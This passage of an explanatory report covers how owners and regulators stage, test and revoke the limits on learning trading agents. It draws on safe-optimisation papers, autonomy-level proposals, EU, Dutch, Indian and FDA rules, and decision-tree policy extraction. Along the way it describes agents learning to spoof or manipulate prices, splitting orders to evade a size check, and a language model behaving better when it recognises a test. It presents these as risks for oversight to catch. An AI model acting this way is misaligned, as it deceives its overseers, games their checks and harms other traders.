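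SafeOpt's theory includes the same protection, because its uncertainty range must hold simultaneously for every setting and after every test. Fixing the range at two standard deviations removes that protection.

### When good behaviour under one limit says little about the next

A market can change after the tests. Ordinary SafeOpt never removes a setting from the safe set, so it may keep using one that has become dangerous. *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (Li, Zagorowska and colleagues, 2024) presents TVSafeOpt, an algorithm that lets the safe set shrink. It subtracts an allowance for how much safety could have changed since the last step.

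In the position-cap example, the owner might believe that the margin can fall by up to $100 a week at any cap. If three weeks pass without a new test, every lower bound falls by $300. The bound at 870 is then $900, so that cap no longer qualifies. The bound at 820 is $1,200, which allows caps up to 840. The owner would have to reduce the cap from 890 to 840, although nothing has gone wrong.

If the allowance is large, the safe set may become empty. TVSafeOpt then stops, which would leave a trading firm with an unsold position, as a kill switch does. Li and colleagues tested the algorithm on artificial data and simulated gas compressors. It needs a known limit on how fast conditions change, and a market crash could exceed any limit that an owner would find practical in ordinary weeks.

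The agent's own behaviour can also change suddenly as the limits widen. Suppose manipulating the price earns $0.001 times the square of the agent's position, but costs $500 in fees and price movements. At position caps of 500 and 700 this loses money, so an agent that learns from profit will avoid it. At 820 it earns about $172. The agent could therefore avoid manipulation through two stages of widening and begin it in the third, even if the market and the learning method stayed the same. An owner who suspects such an incentive should search for it in a simulator with the looser cap, as in Hall's adversarial stress tests, before allowing that cap in real trading.

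If a language model behaves better when it recognises a test, even 30,000 test sessions without a breach would bound the breach rate only in sessions it believes are tests. Records of real trading under the current limit are better evidence, because the model has less reason to think it is being tested. But they are slow to collect, and they don't show what the model would do under a looser limit.

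### Safe settings that small steps cannot reach

Sometimes the best safe setting lies beyond unsafe ones. A fund might be able to hold up to 500 shares safely without a hedge, and each futures contract it sells might offset 2,000 shares. Selling one contract would then make holdings of 1,500 to 2,500 shares safe, but holdings between 500 and 1,500 would be unsafe with or without it. An owner who widens the limit in small steps will therefore stop at 500.

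*GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) crosses such gaps with a backup controller. It first learns from which states the backup can recover. It then tries settings that might be unsafe, and hands control to the backup if the system gets close to the edge of the recoverable states. In tests on a pendulum that has to stay upright on a rotating arm, SafeOpt remained in its starting region, while GoSafe found another region with a slightly better controller, and the pendulum never fell. GoSafe needed well over a hundred tests. A standard optimiser that tolerates failures found a similar controller in 28 tests in one run and 18 in another, but the pendulum failed 10 and 7 times.

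For a trading agent, the backup would have to sell the position or hedge it. Baumann and colleagues could rely on the motor to respond within a fraction of a second, but a market may have no buyers at a reasonable price when the agent needs them. The owner could try the larger holding in a simulator first, or have a person supervise the increase and buy the futures contract before the shares.

### Levels of autonomy for AI agents

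Recent proposals for agents built on language models apply the same idea to whole kinds of action. *Soei* (2026) sets out five levels of autonomy for coding agents, ranging from suggesting code while a person applies every change to merging and deploying code unattended. An agent reaches a level for one class of task when its test results meet that level's requirements, and automatically loses it if later results no longer do, for example after a model upgrade.

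*Trust Before Autonomy* (2026) proposes levels for agents that analyse satellite images in emergencies. Before gaining autonomy, an agent has to repeat past cases and match the products analysts delivered at the time. It then handles live cases alongside the analysts in shadow mode. By the paper's standards, the evidence supports only assistive roles, and no agent has formally passed the first stage.

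In trading, shadow mode has the same weakness as a replay of recorded data, because other traders never react to the agent's orders. The owner would still need a stage with small real orders. A small order may have no visible effect on the market, so increasing order size over several stages is better than a single jump from shadow mode to full size.

These schemes leave the user to set the numbers that are hardest to choose. *Trust Before Autonomy* specifies the order of the stages but not the thresholds for moving between them, and a threshold such as "95% agreement" means little without the number of cases tested. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) argues that the required reliability should rise with autonomy, and that testers should repeat their tests as conditions change. It also reports that agents' consistency has improved little between model generations. An owner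 should therefore run each scenario several times, because one good run may not be typical.

### When to tighten again

Loosening a limit should require strong evidence, and much more than tightening it does, because wrongly loosening a limit can cause an irreversible loss. Wrongly tightening one usually costs some profit until the owner corrects it.

The owner can also use the sequential test to decide when to tighten a limit. Each breach multiplies a warning score by 5, and each clean session lowers it by about 2%, though never below 1. If the owner tightens the limit when the score reaches 20, two breaches separated by ten or fewer clean sessions are enough, as are three with up to 90 clean sessions among them. An agent with an acceptable breach rate of 0.5% would trigger this less than once in a thousand sessions on average. If a breach could cause serious harm, the owner should tighten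 the limit after the first one.

The owner should often tighten a limit before any breach, because the evidence that justified the limit no longer applies. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, distinguishes evidence that is still valid from evidence that applies to present conditions. Even a sound test in a calm market is of little use during a severe disruption. In Shajari's trading example, the agent could then face lower position limits, need a person's approval for each order, or be restricted to making recommendations. It could regain its authority once there was evidence for the new conditions.

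The same reasoning applies to retraining, a new prompt or a change of tools. The old record describes a different agent, so the owner should return to the last limits that the new version's own record supports. A failure in the monitoring system is another reason to tighten the limits, since sessions without a reliable record can't count as clean.

A change to the limits has to apply to orders that have been approved but not yet sent. Shajari gives each version of the agent's authority a number. If an order is approved under version 41 and the limit falls before the order leaves the queue, the order check rejects it because version 42 is now in force. Shajari tested this with a simulated broker. The test shows that the software can enforce a reduced limit, but not that the reduction comes early enough to prevent harm.

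Like Hall's stop limits, a tightened cap can deepen a market fall if it forces the agent to sell. Unless the position itself is dangerous, it is usually better to block new purchases immediately and give the agent time to sell the excess.

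## Legal rules for releasing and retraining learning systems

An owner who retrains an agent may want to keep the limits that the old version had earned, but the law may require a trading firm to get a new test or approval first. The European Union makes firms test and authorise their own algorithms under a set procedure. India requires an exchange to approve changes to the algorithms that brokers offer to retail investors. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a range of changes to a medical device in advance, which suits a product whose maker expects it to keep learning.

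### The European procedure

The EU's rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation supplementing Directive 2014/65/EU* (2016), now numbered 2017/589 and usually called RTS 6. Britain kept the regulation when it left the EU. The regulation applies to investment firms that let a computer determine any part of an order, such as its timing, price or size. ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, says in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) that a firm is not exempt if a trader approves each order, because the computer has still chosen the price or size.

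Before a firm releases the share-buying agent, it has to set out how it will develop and test the agent. The tests must show that the agent does not behave in unintended ways, follows the rules of each exchange, does not contribute to disorderly trading and still works in a stressed market. The firm has to run most of these tests in an environment separate from its live systems. It also checks that the agent communicates properly with each exchange and processes the exchange's data correctly.

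Testers can check a hand-written program against its specification, but a learning agent has only a goal, and Byrd's agent learned to spoof in pursuit of its goal. The firm therefore has to decide which behavior counts as unintended before it can test for it.

A person chosen by senior management then authorises the release. No regulator has to approve it. Article 8 requires the firm to set limits beforehand on:

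- the number of financial instruments the algorithm trades;
- the price, value and number of its orders;
- the positions its strategy may hold;
- the number of trading venues that receive its orders.

Article 8 makes controlled release a legal duty. Under the regulation's preamble, firms should set cautious limits and monitor an algorithm more closely even if it has already traded successfully on another venue. But Article 8 contains no numbers, and no test that an algorithm must pass before the firm widens its limits. A firm could start with a cap of 500 shares and raise it to 50,000 a week later without breaking Article 8. ESMA's briefing partly fills this gap by suggesting that firms consider a new test when they change the thresholds of their risk controls or use an algorithm in new markets. A firm could also write a statistical rule for widening limits into its own procedure.

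Once a year, the firm must assess its algorithms, its governance and its compliance with the law. Its risk managers write a validation report, which internal auditors check and senior management approves, and the firm must correct any deficiencies. The firm also has to test whether its systems can handle twice the highest message and trading volumes of the past six months. This mainly tests capacity, so a system might pass even if the agent inside it would respond to a crash by selling everything. A year is also a long interval for a learning agent, since a firm that retrains weekly will use about 50 versions between assessments.

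### Checks that stay on after release

RTS 6 requires automatic controls and monitoring in addition to testing. Every order must pass checks on its price, value and volume, and a further check limits how many messages the firm sends. Another control disables a strategy after it has run a set number of times, until a member of staff turns it back on. Monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem, and automated surveillance for market manipulation must produce its alerts by the next trading day.

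ESMA's briefing, which followed a review prompted by a 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets, describes how strict the order checks should be. It uses "hard block" for a limit that traders cannot override, even with someone else's consent, until the firm has thoroughly reviewed the limit. RTS 6 allows a firm to submit a blocked order in exceptional circumstances, but only if the risk managers verify it and a designated person authorises it.

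A trader might also get around a hard block by splitting an order. If the cap is 10,000 shares, the check will reject an order for 12,000 but accept two orders for 6,000. ESMA therefore expects firms to apply their limits to the original order as well as to the pieces, and to add up the pieces as an algorithm sends them. A learning agent could learn to split orders too, because it will earn more from smaller orders that are accepted than from large ones that are rejected. Its owner may not notice unless the check covers the total.

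The kill function must let the firm cancel any or all of its unfilled orders immediately. The firm must therefore know which algorithm, trader or client sent each order. Like Hall's kill switch, the function leaves the firm holding whatever the agent has bought. But RTS 6 also requires firms to plan how they will manage the remaining positions and how to shut an algorithm down without disrupting the market.

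In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, requires similar limits before a trade. A broker with direct access to an exchange must block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, and orders whose price or size looks like an error. The broker must control these checks itself, so a customer cannot switch them off. The EU has a comparable rule for firms that give clients direct electronic access to a trading venue.

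These checks apply to the orders an agent sends, so they work the same way for every version of it. The American rule does not require a customer's model to be retested after retraining. But an agent can spoof, or learn to trade too cautiously, without exceeding any limit on price or size. Retraining could introduce such behaviour and every order would still pass the checks, so the firm also needs a rule for when to repeat its tests.

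### When retraining calls for a new test

RTS 6 requires further testing after a substantial change to an algorithmic trading system. A person chosen by senior management must also review any material change to the live systems before it is made, in more depth for larger changes. The regulation does not specifically address AI, so firms have had to work out whether retraining a model counts as such a change.

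ESMA's briefing defines a material change as any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, its risks or its compliance with the rules. Firms should consider a new test after changes such as retraining a machine-learning component, introducing new decision rules, using different order types or changing data supplier. ESMA (2026) describes the briefing as non-binding, so a firm does not break the law simply by departing from this list, but it should expect its national regulator to ask why it did.

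Read literally, ESMA's definition covers nearly every update to a learning agent, because training is meant to change what the agent does. An agent that learns from each trade would need a new test after each trade. In practice, the firm would have to trade with a frozen policy while a copy learned separately, then test the copy and replace the frozen policy with it. The alternative is to treat small updates as immaterial, but ESMA warns that minor recalibrations could then add up to an untested material change in the model's output.

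The EU's AI Act adds little to this for now. ESMA notes that the Act does not currently treat AI-based trading as a high-risk use, although the list of high-risk uses is reviewed every year. RTS 6 is more demanding and requires a firm's compliance staff to have at least a general understanding of how its algorithms work. ESMA concludes that the algorithms should be explainable and that the firm must be able to explain how AI affects the algorithms' decisions. A firm that retrains its algorithms every week may have to revise this explanation just as often.

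### Ten updates that each pass

Suppose a firm retests its agent only if an update changes the average size of its orders by more than 5%. The firm measures this by running every version on the same recorded market situations. The tested version's average order is 400 shares, and each of the next ten weekly updates raises the average by 4%.

| Version | Average order (shares) | Change from previous version | Change from tested version |
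|---|---|---|---|
| Tested version | 400 | | |
| After 1 update | 416 | 4% | 4% |
| After 2 updates | 433 | 4% | 8% |
| After 5 updates | 487 | 4% | 22% |
| After 10 updates | 592 | 4% | 48% |

Every update passes because the firm compares each version with the one before it, but by the end the agent's orders are 48% larger than those of the version the firm tested. The firm should have compared each version with the last one it tested, which would have made a new test necessary at the second update.

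This can happen even if the updates don't all move the average in the same direction. If each one is equally likely to raise or lower it by 4%, the typical total change after ten updates is about 4% × √10, or 13%, which is more than twice the threshold.

Comparing each version with the last tested one leaves a smaller gap. The firm would test every second update and use that version as its new starting point. If each test checks only whether the agent still behaves much as it did at the last one, the agent could pass all five and still end up placing orders of 592 shares. The firm can prevent this by adding a fixed limit. If any version with an average order above 500 shares needs a full review, the sixth update will trigger one, at 506 shares.

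An average can also hide a dangerous change. Suppose crashes make up 1% of the recorded situations, and an update triples the agent's orders in crashes but doesn't change its other orders. The overall average rises only 2%, from 400 to 408 shares, so the update passes. The firm would have to measure crashes separately to detect the change.

### The records the Dutch regulator wants

A log of software changes may not show that a self-learning algorithm's behaviour has drifted. RTS 6 requires firms to record when they made each material change to their trading software, who made it, who approved it and what it was. But the AFM points out in its April 2026 study that new data or market changes can cause the algorithm's behaviour to drift while its code stays the same.

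The AFM calls for firms to show that constraints still work after retraining. To support this, it proposes that firms' records should cover at least model versions, retraining history, changes to the objective function, and a log of interventions. An objective function is the formula that a model is trained to maximise, such as profit minus penalties.

Suppose a regulator asks in December why an agent cancelled hundreds of orders on 3 March. The version record identifies the policy trading that day, and the retraining history identifies the data it had learned from. The record of the objective might show that in February the firm halved the penalty for quick cancellations. The intervention log would show whether anyone had paused the agent or overruled it. An auditor would also need a record of what the agent observed at the time, which none of these four provides.

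These records show what happened, but they do not establish that the constraints work. To test that, the firm could put each new version through the same set of situations in which a breach would be profitable, and count the breaches it attempts. A rise from two attempts in 1,000 situations to 30 would be a clear warning, even if the order checks had blocked them all.

The AFM presents its study as a starting point for debate, so these are not yet legal duties, but its supervision is moving in the same direction. In *Expectations for the use of algorithmic trading further clarified* (2026), published on 1 April, the AFM announced that it would request validation reports from a number of firms and banks in the third quarter. It expects firms to define a material change consistently and to make sure that their algorithms are explainable and auditable. It no longer expects firms to send updates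 between the start and the end of their algorithmic trading on a Dutch venue, which reduces paperwork but makes the firms' own records more important.

### India's treatment of opaque algorithms

The AFM's study suggests that well-governed AI could face more predictable requirements, while opaque systems receive closer scrutiny. India's securities regulator, SEBI, already makes a similar distinction for retail investors. *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025) classifies an algorithm as a "white box" if users can see, understand and replicate its logic, and as a "black box" otherwise.

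A broker must get the exchange's approval for each algorithm it offers and for any change to one. The provider of a black-box algorithm must also register as a research analyst and keep a detailed research report on the algorithm. If the logic changes, the provider must register the changed version as a new algorithm and write a new report. Every order carries an identifier for the algorithm that produced it, so the exchange can stop one algorithm without affecting the others.

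According to SEBI (2025), the rules have applied to all brokers since 1 April 2026, after two extensions. The Indian broker Angel One says registration takes ten working days, or seven for an algorithm that only executes orders and has disclosed logic.

It is unclear what counts as a change of logic in a neural network. Retraining changes the weights but may leave the code unchanged. If new weights count as new logic, a provider that retrains weekly needs about 50 registrations and 50 research reports a year, and each version is at least two weeks old before it can trade. If they do not count, the algorithm could change completely under its original research report. SEBI left the exchanges to specify when an algorithm needs a new approval.

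Publishing the weights would probably not solve the provider's problem, because SEBI's definition of a white box requires an algorithm's decisions to be both reproducible and understandable. Anyone could reproduce the network's decisions from its weights, but few users could understand them. A fixed rule set would easily qualify, so the Indian rules encourage providers to offer simple algorithms that do not learn. That may be good for customers, who can see what they are buying, but it offers less protection to other traders, because a program with clear logic can still spoof, as Byrd's hand-written one did.

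The rules also treat investors who write their own algorithms more leniently. These investors have to register only if their algorithm exceeds a certain speed, which Angel One gives as ten orders a second. A slow agent that an investor built from a language model could be as opaque as any black box and still need no registration. A few orders a day would probably do little harm to the market, so the exemption is reasonable for a single investor. It would be less reasonable if thousands of investors built similar agents that all sold at the same time.

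### Approving changes to a medical device in advance

The FDA faces the same problem with software that diagnoses disease. FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) explains that the maker of a device usually needs a new clearance before selling a version with a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Even a maker that modifies its software to significantly improve patients' outcomes will probably have to apply again, so successful learning creates extra work for the maker.

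The FDA's rule also covers small changes that add up. In its slides, the FDA tells makers to compare a modified device with the most recently cleared version. The ten updates to the trading agent would have failed such a comparison.

A predetermined change control plan relaxes the usual rule by letting the maker change a device without applying again, provided it described the changes when it applied to sell the device and the FDA authorised the plan. The details below come from FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), reissued that August, keeps the same three parts of the plan. A hypothetical example is a program that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays, catching 90% of cases and wrongly flagging 10% of healthy patients.

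The plan begins with a description of the modifications. The maker might want to retrain the program every three months on new X-rays and make it work with two more brands of scanner. The maker has to specify how often it will update the program, whether software or people will carry out the updates, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The FDA recommends limiting the plan to a small number of specific changes that the maker can test. The changes must stay within the device's intended use, so the plan could not turn the pneumonia detector into a cancer detector.

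Next comes the modification protocol, which sets out how the maker will develop, test and release each change. It has four components:

- **Data management** covers how the maker collects new X-rays and keeps the test images separate from the training images.
- **Retraining** covers which parts of the model may change and what triggers an update, such as a certain number of new images.
- **Performance evaluation** sets the measures, the statistical tests and the pass marks in advance.
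- **Update procedures** cover how the maker releases a new version, informs users and monitors the results.

Suppose the pass marks require the program to catch at least 90% of cases and flag at most 10% of healthy patients. A retrained version that catches 94% of cases but flags 13% of healthy patients fails. Unless the maker can trace the failure to a cause outside the plan, it must record the result and keep the old version in use, even if some hospitals would prefer the new one. Setting the pass marks beforehand stops the maker from choosing a standard that the latest version meets.

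The evaluation should compare each new version with both the original device and the latest version. If the first update catches 95% of cases and the second catches 92%, the second is better than the original but worse than the version it would replace. Comparing only with the latest version, however, could miss a series of small declines. The maker should also test the changes together, since retraining and a new brand of scanner might each be harmless alone but cause errors when combined.

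The last part is an impact assessment, which describes the benefits and risks of the changes and links each risk to the tests that should control it. For example, if most of the new X-rays come from one large hospital, the program could get better there and worse elsewhere. The maker might then require the program to pass the tests separately for each group of hospitals.

The guidance consists of recommendations, but if a maker departs from an authorised plan, the device would generally become illegal to sell and the FDA could have it seized. Widening the plan usually requires a new application. The guidance is still open to continued learning, with updates as rare as once a year or continuous while the device is in use. The FDA is also willing to consider automatic updates, but recommends that makers set clear boundaries for these and discuss them with the agency first.

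### Testing each change or approving a range

A change plan removes the regulator's review of each version, but the maker still has to test every one. These systems therefore differ mainly in who has to approve a change, and when. Plans would make a large difference in India, where an exchange has to approve each modification, and less in the EU, where firms authorise their own updates.

A European trading firm could already write such a plan into its testing procedure. It might retrain its agent every week on the latest 60 days of data, with the same inputs and reward. A new version could replace the old one if it attempted no breaches in a fixed set of tests and its average order stayed within 10% of the original version's in both calm and crashing markets. Any other change would need a full review. The firm's designated person would still have to authorise each substantial update, but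 could do so quickly because the criteria would already be settled.

The main argument for a full review of every change is that a neural network's behaviour can be hard to predict from its weights. Two versions may both be safe while a version with weights halfway between them is not. A plan therefore has to define its range by what the agent does, and it can only include behaviour that its writers have thought of. The FDA similarly considers it difficult to assess in advance most changes to the conditions or patients a device is for.

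Unlike pneumonia, which doesn't adapt to the program that detects it on X-rays, other traders respond to a new trading agent and may try to exploit it. A plan that was adequate in January could therefore be out of date by June. If a firm puts dozens of versions through the same tests, a bad one may eventually pass by luck.

Full reviews take time, and a learning agent loses value while it waits. Suppose a freshly trained agent saves its owner $1,000 a day compared with a fixed schedule, and the saving falls by $25 each trading day after training. A full review costs $5,000 and takes ten trading days. A test under a plan costs $500 and takes one day.

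| Approach | Retraining interval | Average saving per day | Cost of approval per day | Net saving per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | 5 trading days | $700 | $1,000 | −$300 |
| Full review | 20 trading days | $512.50 | $250 | $262.50 |
| Plan | 5 trading days | $925 | $100 | $825 |

With full reviews, the owner does best by retraining every 20 days. Retraining weekly would cost more in reviews than the agent saves. The plan makes weekly retraining worthwhile and more than triples the net saving. After 40 days without retraining, a policy would be no better than the fixed schedule.

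More frequent releases also mean more chances for a mistake. In a year of 250 trading days, the plan releases 50 versions, while full reviews allow 12 or 13. If each version has a 1% chance of containing a harmful flaw that its tests missed, the chance of at least one such flaw is about 40% under the plan and 12% with full reviews. The plan is still the better choice if a flaw costs less than $375,000 on average. Between $375,000 and $525,000, full reviews are better. Above $525,000, the fixed schedule is best, even though it means giving up on learning.

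These figures assume that a full review is no better at finding flaws than a test under the plan. If it is better, full reviews become worthwhile at a lower point. The figures also depend on which costs the calculation includes. A firm whose agent misleads other traders may bear little of the harm, so a firm that writes its own plan is likely to make the range too wide. This is a good reason to have a regulator authorise the plan, as the FDA does.

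Slow approval can also change how firms retrain. A firm that has to wait for each review will save up its changes, so each new version will differ more from the last and be harder to test. The firm may also be tempted to describe a large change as a minor recalibration. A plan reduces both temptations because it makes routine updates easy and states in advance, in writing, what counts as routine.

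When an agent is valuable because it keeps learning, full reviews turn it into a series of frozen policies, each somewhat out of date. A plan lets the agent keep learning, but only in directions that somebody anticipated. The share-buying agent could get better at timing its purchases, but if it discovered a new way to trade, it would have to wait for a review. The owner will sometimes lose a valuable improvement because of that delay, but the delay would also have given someone a chance to catch Byrd's spoofing agent.

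## Replacing a learned policy with a decision tree

Regulators in Europe and India favour trading algorithms that people can understand. A firm could satisfy this preference more easily with a decision tree than with a neural network. A decision tree is a set of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the price is below its recent average, and each series of answers leads to an action. The questions and actions are the tree's nodes, and the action nodes are called leaves. A small tree that nobody updates is a fixed rule set, even if a computer learned it from data.

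### Copying a neural network

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) presents VIPER, a method for training a decision tree to imitate a neural network. A tree fitted only to records of what the network does can make a small mistake and end up in a situation the network never encountered, where the records don't show what to do.

An earlier algorithm, DAGGER, solves this problem by letting the tree act. It looks up what the network would have done in each situation the tree reached, adds these answers to the data and trains a new tree. VIPER does the same, but gives more weight to situations where a mistake would be expensive. The weight of a situation s is

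w(s) = V(s) − the lowest Q(s, a) of any action a,

where V(s) is the reward the network can expect from then on, and Q(s, a) is the reward it can expect if it takes action a first. Suppose an execution agent expects to save $100 over the rest of the day. In a quiet minute, the worst possible order would reduce this to $99, so the weight is 1. Just before the deadline, the worst order would turn the saving into a $400 loss, so the weight is 500. The second situation will appear about 500 times as often in the training data, and a small tree will use its few questions on decisions like that one.

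The weighting makes the trees much smaller. In the Atari game Pong, VIPER's tree needed 769 nodes for a perfect score and DAGGER's needed 7,967. Bastani and colleagues also prove that a close relative of VIPER loses at most roughly T × ε compared with the network, where T is the number of decisions and ε is the average weighted error in training. The proof does not cover decision trees, because it relies on a mathematical property that their training lacks, so a firm has to test or verify each tree.

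### What the researchers proved about the trees

| Task | Nodes in tree | Tree's reward | Network's reward | What they proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 | How far inputs can change without changing the action, in five situations |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 | The repaired tree never loses |
| Balancing a pole on a moving cart | 3 | 200 | 200 | The pole stays up for ten steps |
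| Half-cheetah (a simulated runner) | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 | Nothing |

In the simplified version of Pong, a ball bounces off three walls and the player uses a paddle at the bottom to keep it from getting past. The tree always chooses the same action within each region of positions and speeds, and simple linear equations describe how the ball moves. Bastani and colleagues could therefore give the whole system to a solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy equations and inequalities. They used it to search for a ball that starts in the upper half of the screen and fails to return there within 40 steps. If no such ball exists, the tree can play forever without losing.

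The solver found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it, although the tree had played perfectly in tests. A tree that loses about 6% of the time could still play 50 perfect games in a row. The researchers fixed the fault by adding a question at the top of the tree that leads to a safer action in that region. The solver then found no more failures, and each check took less than five seconds. The original network handled that ball correctly, but the researchers could not tell whether it would miss others.

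The result for the pole is weaker because it covers only ten steps and uses an approximation of how the pole moves. The researchers also wanted to prove that a controller would bring the pole to rest, but found that neither the network nor its tree would do so, despite their perfect scores. So they trained another tree with a different teacher and proved that this tree was stable when the pole was close to upright.

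They could not prove that the 769-node tree wins at Atari Pong because they had no equations for the game. A trading firm likewise has no equations for its competitors. The firm can prove that a tree never places an order above 500 shares by checking its leaves, but a size check on each order already guarantees that. Proving that the tree never loses more than $10,000 in a day would require a model of how prices move, and the proof would be only as reliable as that model.

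### A decision tree for trade execution

*Risk-Sensitive Compact Decision Trees for Autonomous Execution* (Vyetrenko and Xu, 2019) describes an execution agent whose policy is small enough to turn into a tree directly, rather than by imitating a neural network. The agent places each part of a large order either passively, as a limit order, or aggressively, as a market order. Passive orders are cheaper but may not fill.

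In their example, the agent observes one variable about its own remaining position and three about the market. Vyetrenko and Xu divide these into two, two, three and four ranges, which gives 48 possible situations. The agent learns the value of both actions in each situation by Q-learning, with an adjustment for risk. If x is the difference between the latest result and the agent's estimate, the agent learns from

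U(x) = (1 − β)x when x is positive, and (1 + β)x otherwise.

With β at 0.5, a result that is $10 better than expected counts as $5 better, while one that is $10 worse counts as $15 worse. Passive orders have more variable results, so they become less attractive as β rises. The agent placed only passive orders with β at 0 and only aggressive ones with β at 1.

A standard algorithm then turns the table of 48 situations into a tree by merging situations with the same action. For example, when the first three variables are in their highest ranges, the agent trades passively if the fourth is also in its highest range and aggressively otherwise, so one test of the fourth variable replaces four rows of the table. The tree needs at most 48 leaves.

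In a simulation based on futures data, the tree's trading costs were 32% lower than those of an existing strategy that did not use reinforcement learning, but their standard deviation was 27% higher. Vyetrenko and Xu did not compare the tree with a neural network, so this result does not show how much a firm would lose by choosing the tree. They also did not prove anything about the tree's behaviour. Their simulator moves the price against the agent after a large aggressive order but gives passive orders no effect on the market, so it cannot show whether the agent's passive orders, some of which it cancels, would mislead other traders.

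### How much a cap leaves to learn

Limits can turn a learned policy into a rule without any imitation. Suppose an agent must buy 12 lots in six periods. Without a cap, it has 17!/(12! × 5!) = 6,188 possible schedules. With a cap of 2 lots per period, the only possible schedule is 2 lots in every period.

To see what the agent could gain by learning, suppose the price in each period is equally likely to be low or high, and each lot costs $10 more at the high price. The agent sees the price before buying, and its orders don't affect the price. The last column shows the average extra cost of buying at high prices under the best possible policy.

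| Cap per period | Possible schedules | Average extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 lots | 1 | $60.00 |
| 3 lots | 336 | $33.75 |
| 4 lots | 1,751 | $18.75 |
| None | 6,188 | $1.88 |

At the tightest cap, the agent has nothing to learn about how much to buy. It could still learn whether to place each order passively or aggressively, as Vyetrenko and Xu's agent does, and there are 64 ways to make that choice over six periods. To know whether a limit has made learning pointless, an owner has to consider every choice the agent has left.

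The number of schedules is a poor guide to the value of learning. Raising the cap from 2 to 3 makes only about 5% of the schedules available but achieves 45% of the saving possible with no cap. The shadow price of the cap is more useful to an owner because it is measured in money.

The best policy with a cap of 3 is also simple enough for a person to write. If the lots still to buy equal three times the number of periods left, it buys 3 whatever the price. Otherwise, it buys 3 when the price is low and none when it is high. As with the Pong tree, the test at the top is necessary. Without it, the policy fails if fewer than four of the six prices are low, which happens 66% of the time.

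The repaired tree always finishes if every order fills, and this is easy to prove. Define the spare capacity as three times the number of periods left, minus the lots still to buy. It starts at 6. Buying 3 lots leaves it unchanged, and buying none reduces it by 3. When it reaches zero, the new question forces the agent to buy, so it never becomes negative. When no periods are left, any lots still to buy would make it negative, so there can be none. The proof needs no model of prices, unlike a proof about profits.

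### One permitted action, a frozen policy and readable rules

People may call an agent "rule-based" because it has only one permitted action, because its policy is frozen, or because a person can read its rules. Each of these can be true without the other two.

| Agent | One permitted action | Frozen policy | Readable rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must buy exactly 10% of the volume forecast by a network that the firm retrains every night | Yes | No | No |
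| Trades with a large neural network that no longer learns | No | Yes | No |
| Uses a small tree that the firm learns again every night | No | No | Yes |
| Uses the repaired tree with a cap of 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Must buy 2 lots in every period | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first agent has no choice, yet its orders could double overnight because the forecast changed, and nobody could easily say why. A version of the third agent is quite realistic, since Vyetrenko and Xu point out that their agent could keep learning while it trades. The rules its owner read one day could be out of date the next.

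A fixed rule set has to be both frozen and readable, but it can leave the agent many permitted actions. Different regulations depend on different properties. India's "white box" category requires readable logic, while a European firm's duty to consider a new test after retraining depends on whether the policy has changed. Telling a regulator that an agent has few permitted actions doesn't establish that its logic is readable or that its policy is unchanged.

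An agent can also have several permitted actions and always choose the same one, as Vyetrenko and Xu's did when β was 0. Unlike an agent with only one permitted action, it may start using others if its owner changes β or retrains it.

### Trees that are too long to read

*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that VIPER's deeper trees are explicit but too large for people to work through themselves. With a 9,757-node tree, a person can follow a single path to see which conditions led to an action, but couldn't read the whole tree and predict what it will do.

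Smaller trees sometimes perform much worse. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, copied networks into trees with at most 1,024 leaves:

| Task | Network's reward | Tree's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 500 | 488 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 149 | 233 |
| Half-cheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Two-legged walker | 3,917 | 1,815 |

The tree may have beaten the network at landing because the network had learned quirks of its training data. But on the two walking and running tasks, the trees lost about half the reward, and a tree with even 1,024 leaves is far too large for a person to read.

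Ringer and Tokic then shortened the trees. Their most successful method removes the branches that the agent uses least, as long as the average reward does not fall too far. In another version of the landing task, this cut the tree from 1,024 leaves to 32 and lowered its average reward from 237 to 206. This could be dangerous for a trading agent, because its least-used branch may be the one for a market crash. If the test sessions contain no crash, removing that branch does not lower the reward in the test. VIPER's weighting is safer in this respect, as long as the training data include some crashes.

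Other researchers search directly for the best small tree. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees do not perform as well as possible for their size. *SPOT* (Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues, 2025) computes optimal trees about ten times faster than earlier methods. These methods need a model of how each action changes the situation, which a trading firm would first have to estimate.

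Nobody has settled how small a tree must be to count as interpretable. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) reports that there is no clear definition of an interpretable policy, and that no type of policy gives the best balance of readability and performance on every task. A firm could instead show its compliance staff the tree and twenty market situations, and measure how often they correctly predict the order the tree would place.

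### Verifying the network itself

In 2018, decision trees were much faster to verify than neural networks. Bastani and colleagues measured how much the inputs to their Pong-playing tree could change before it chose a different action. Each measurement took less than 2.9 seconds. The same measurement on a neural network took between 12 and 649 seconds in four situations, and the program had no answer after an hour in the fifth situation.

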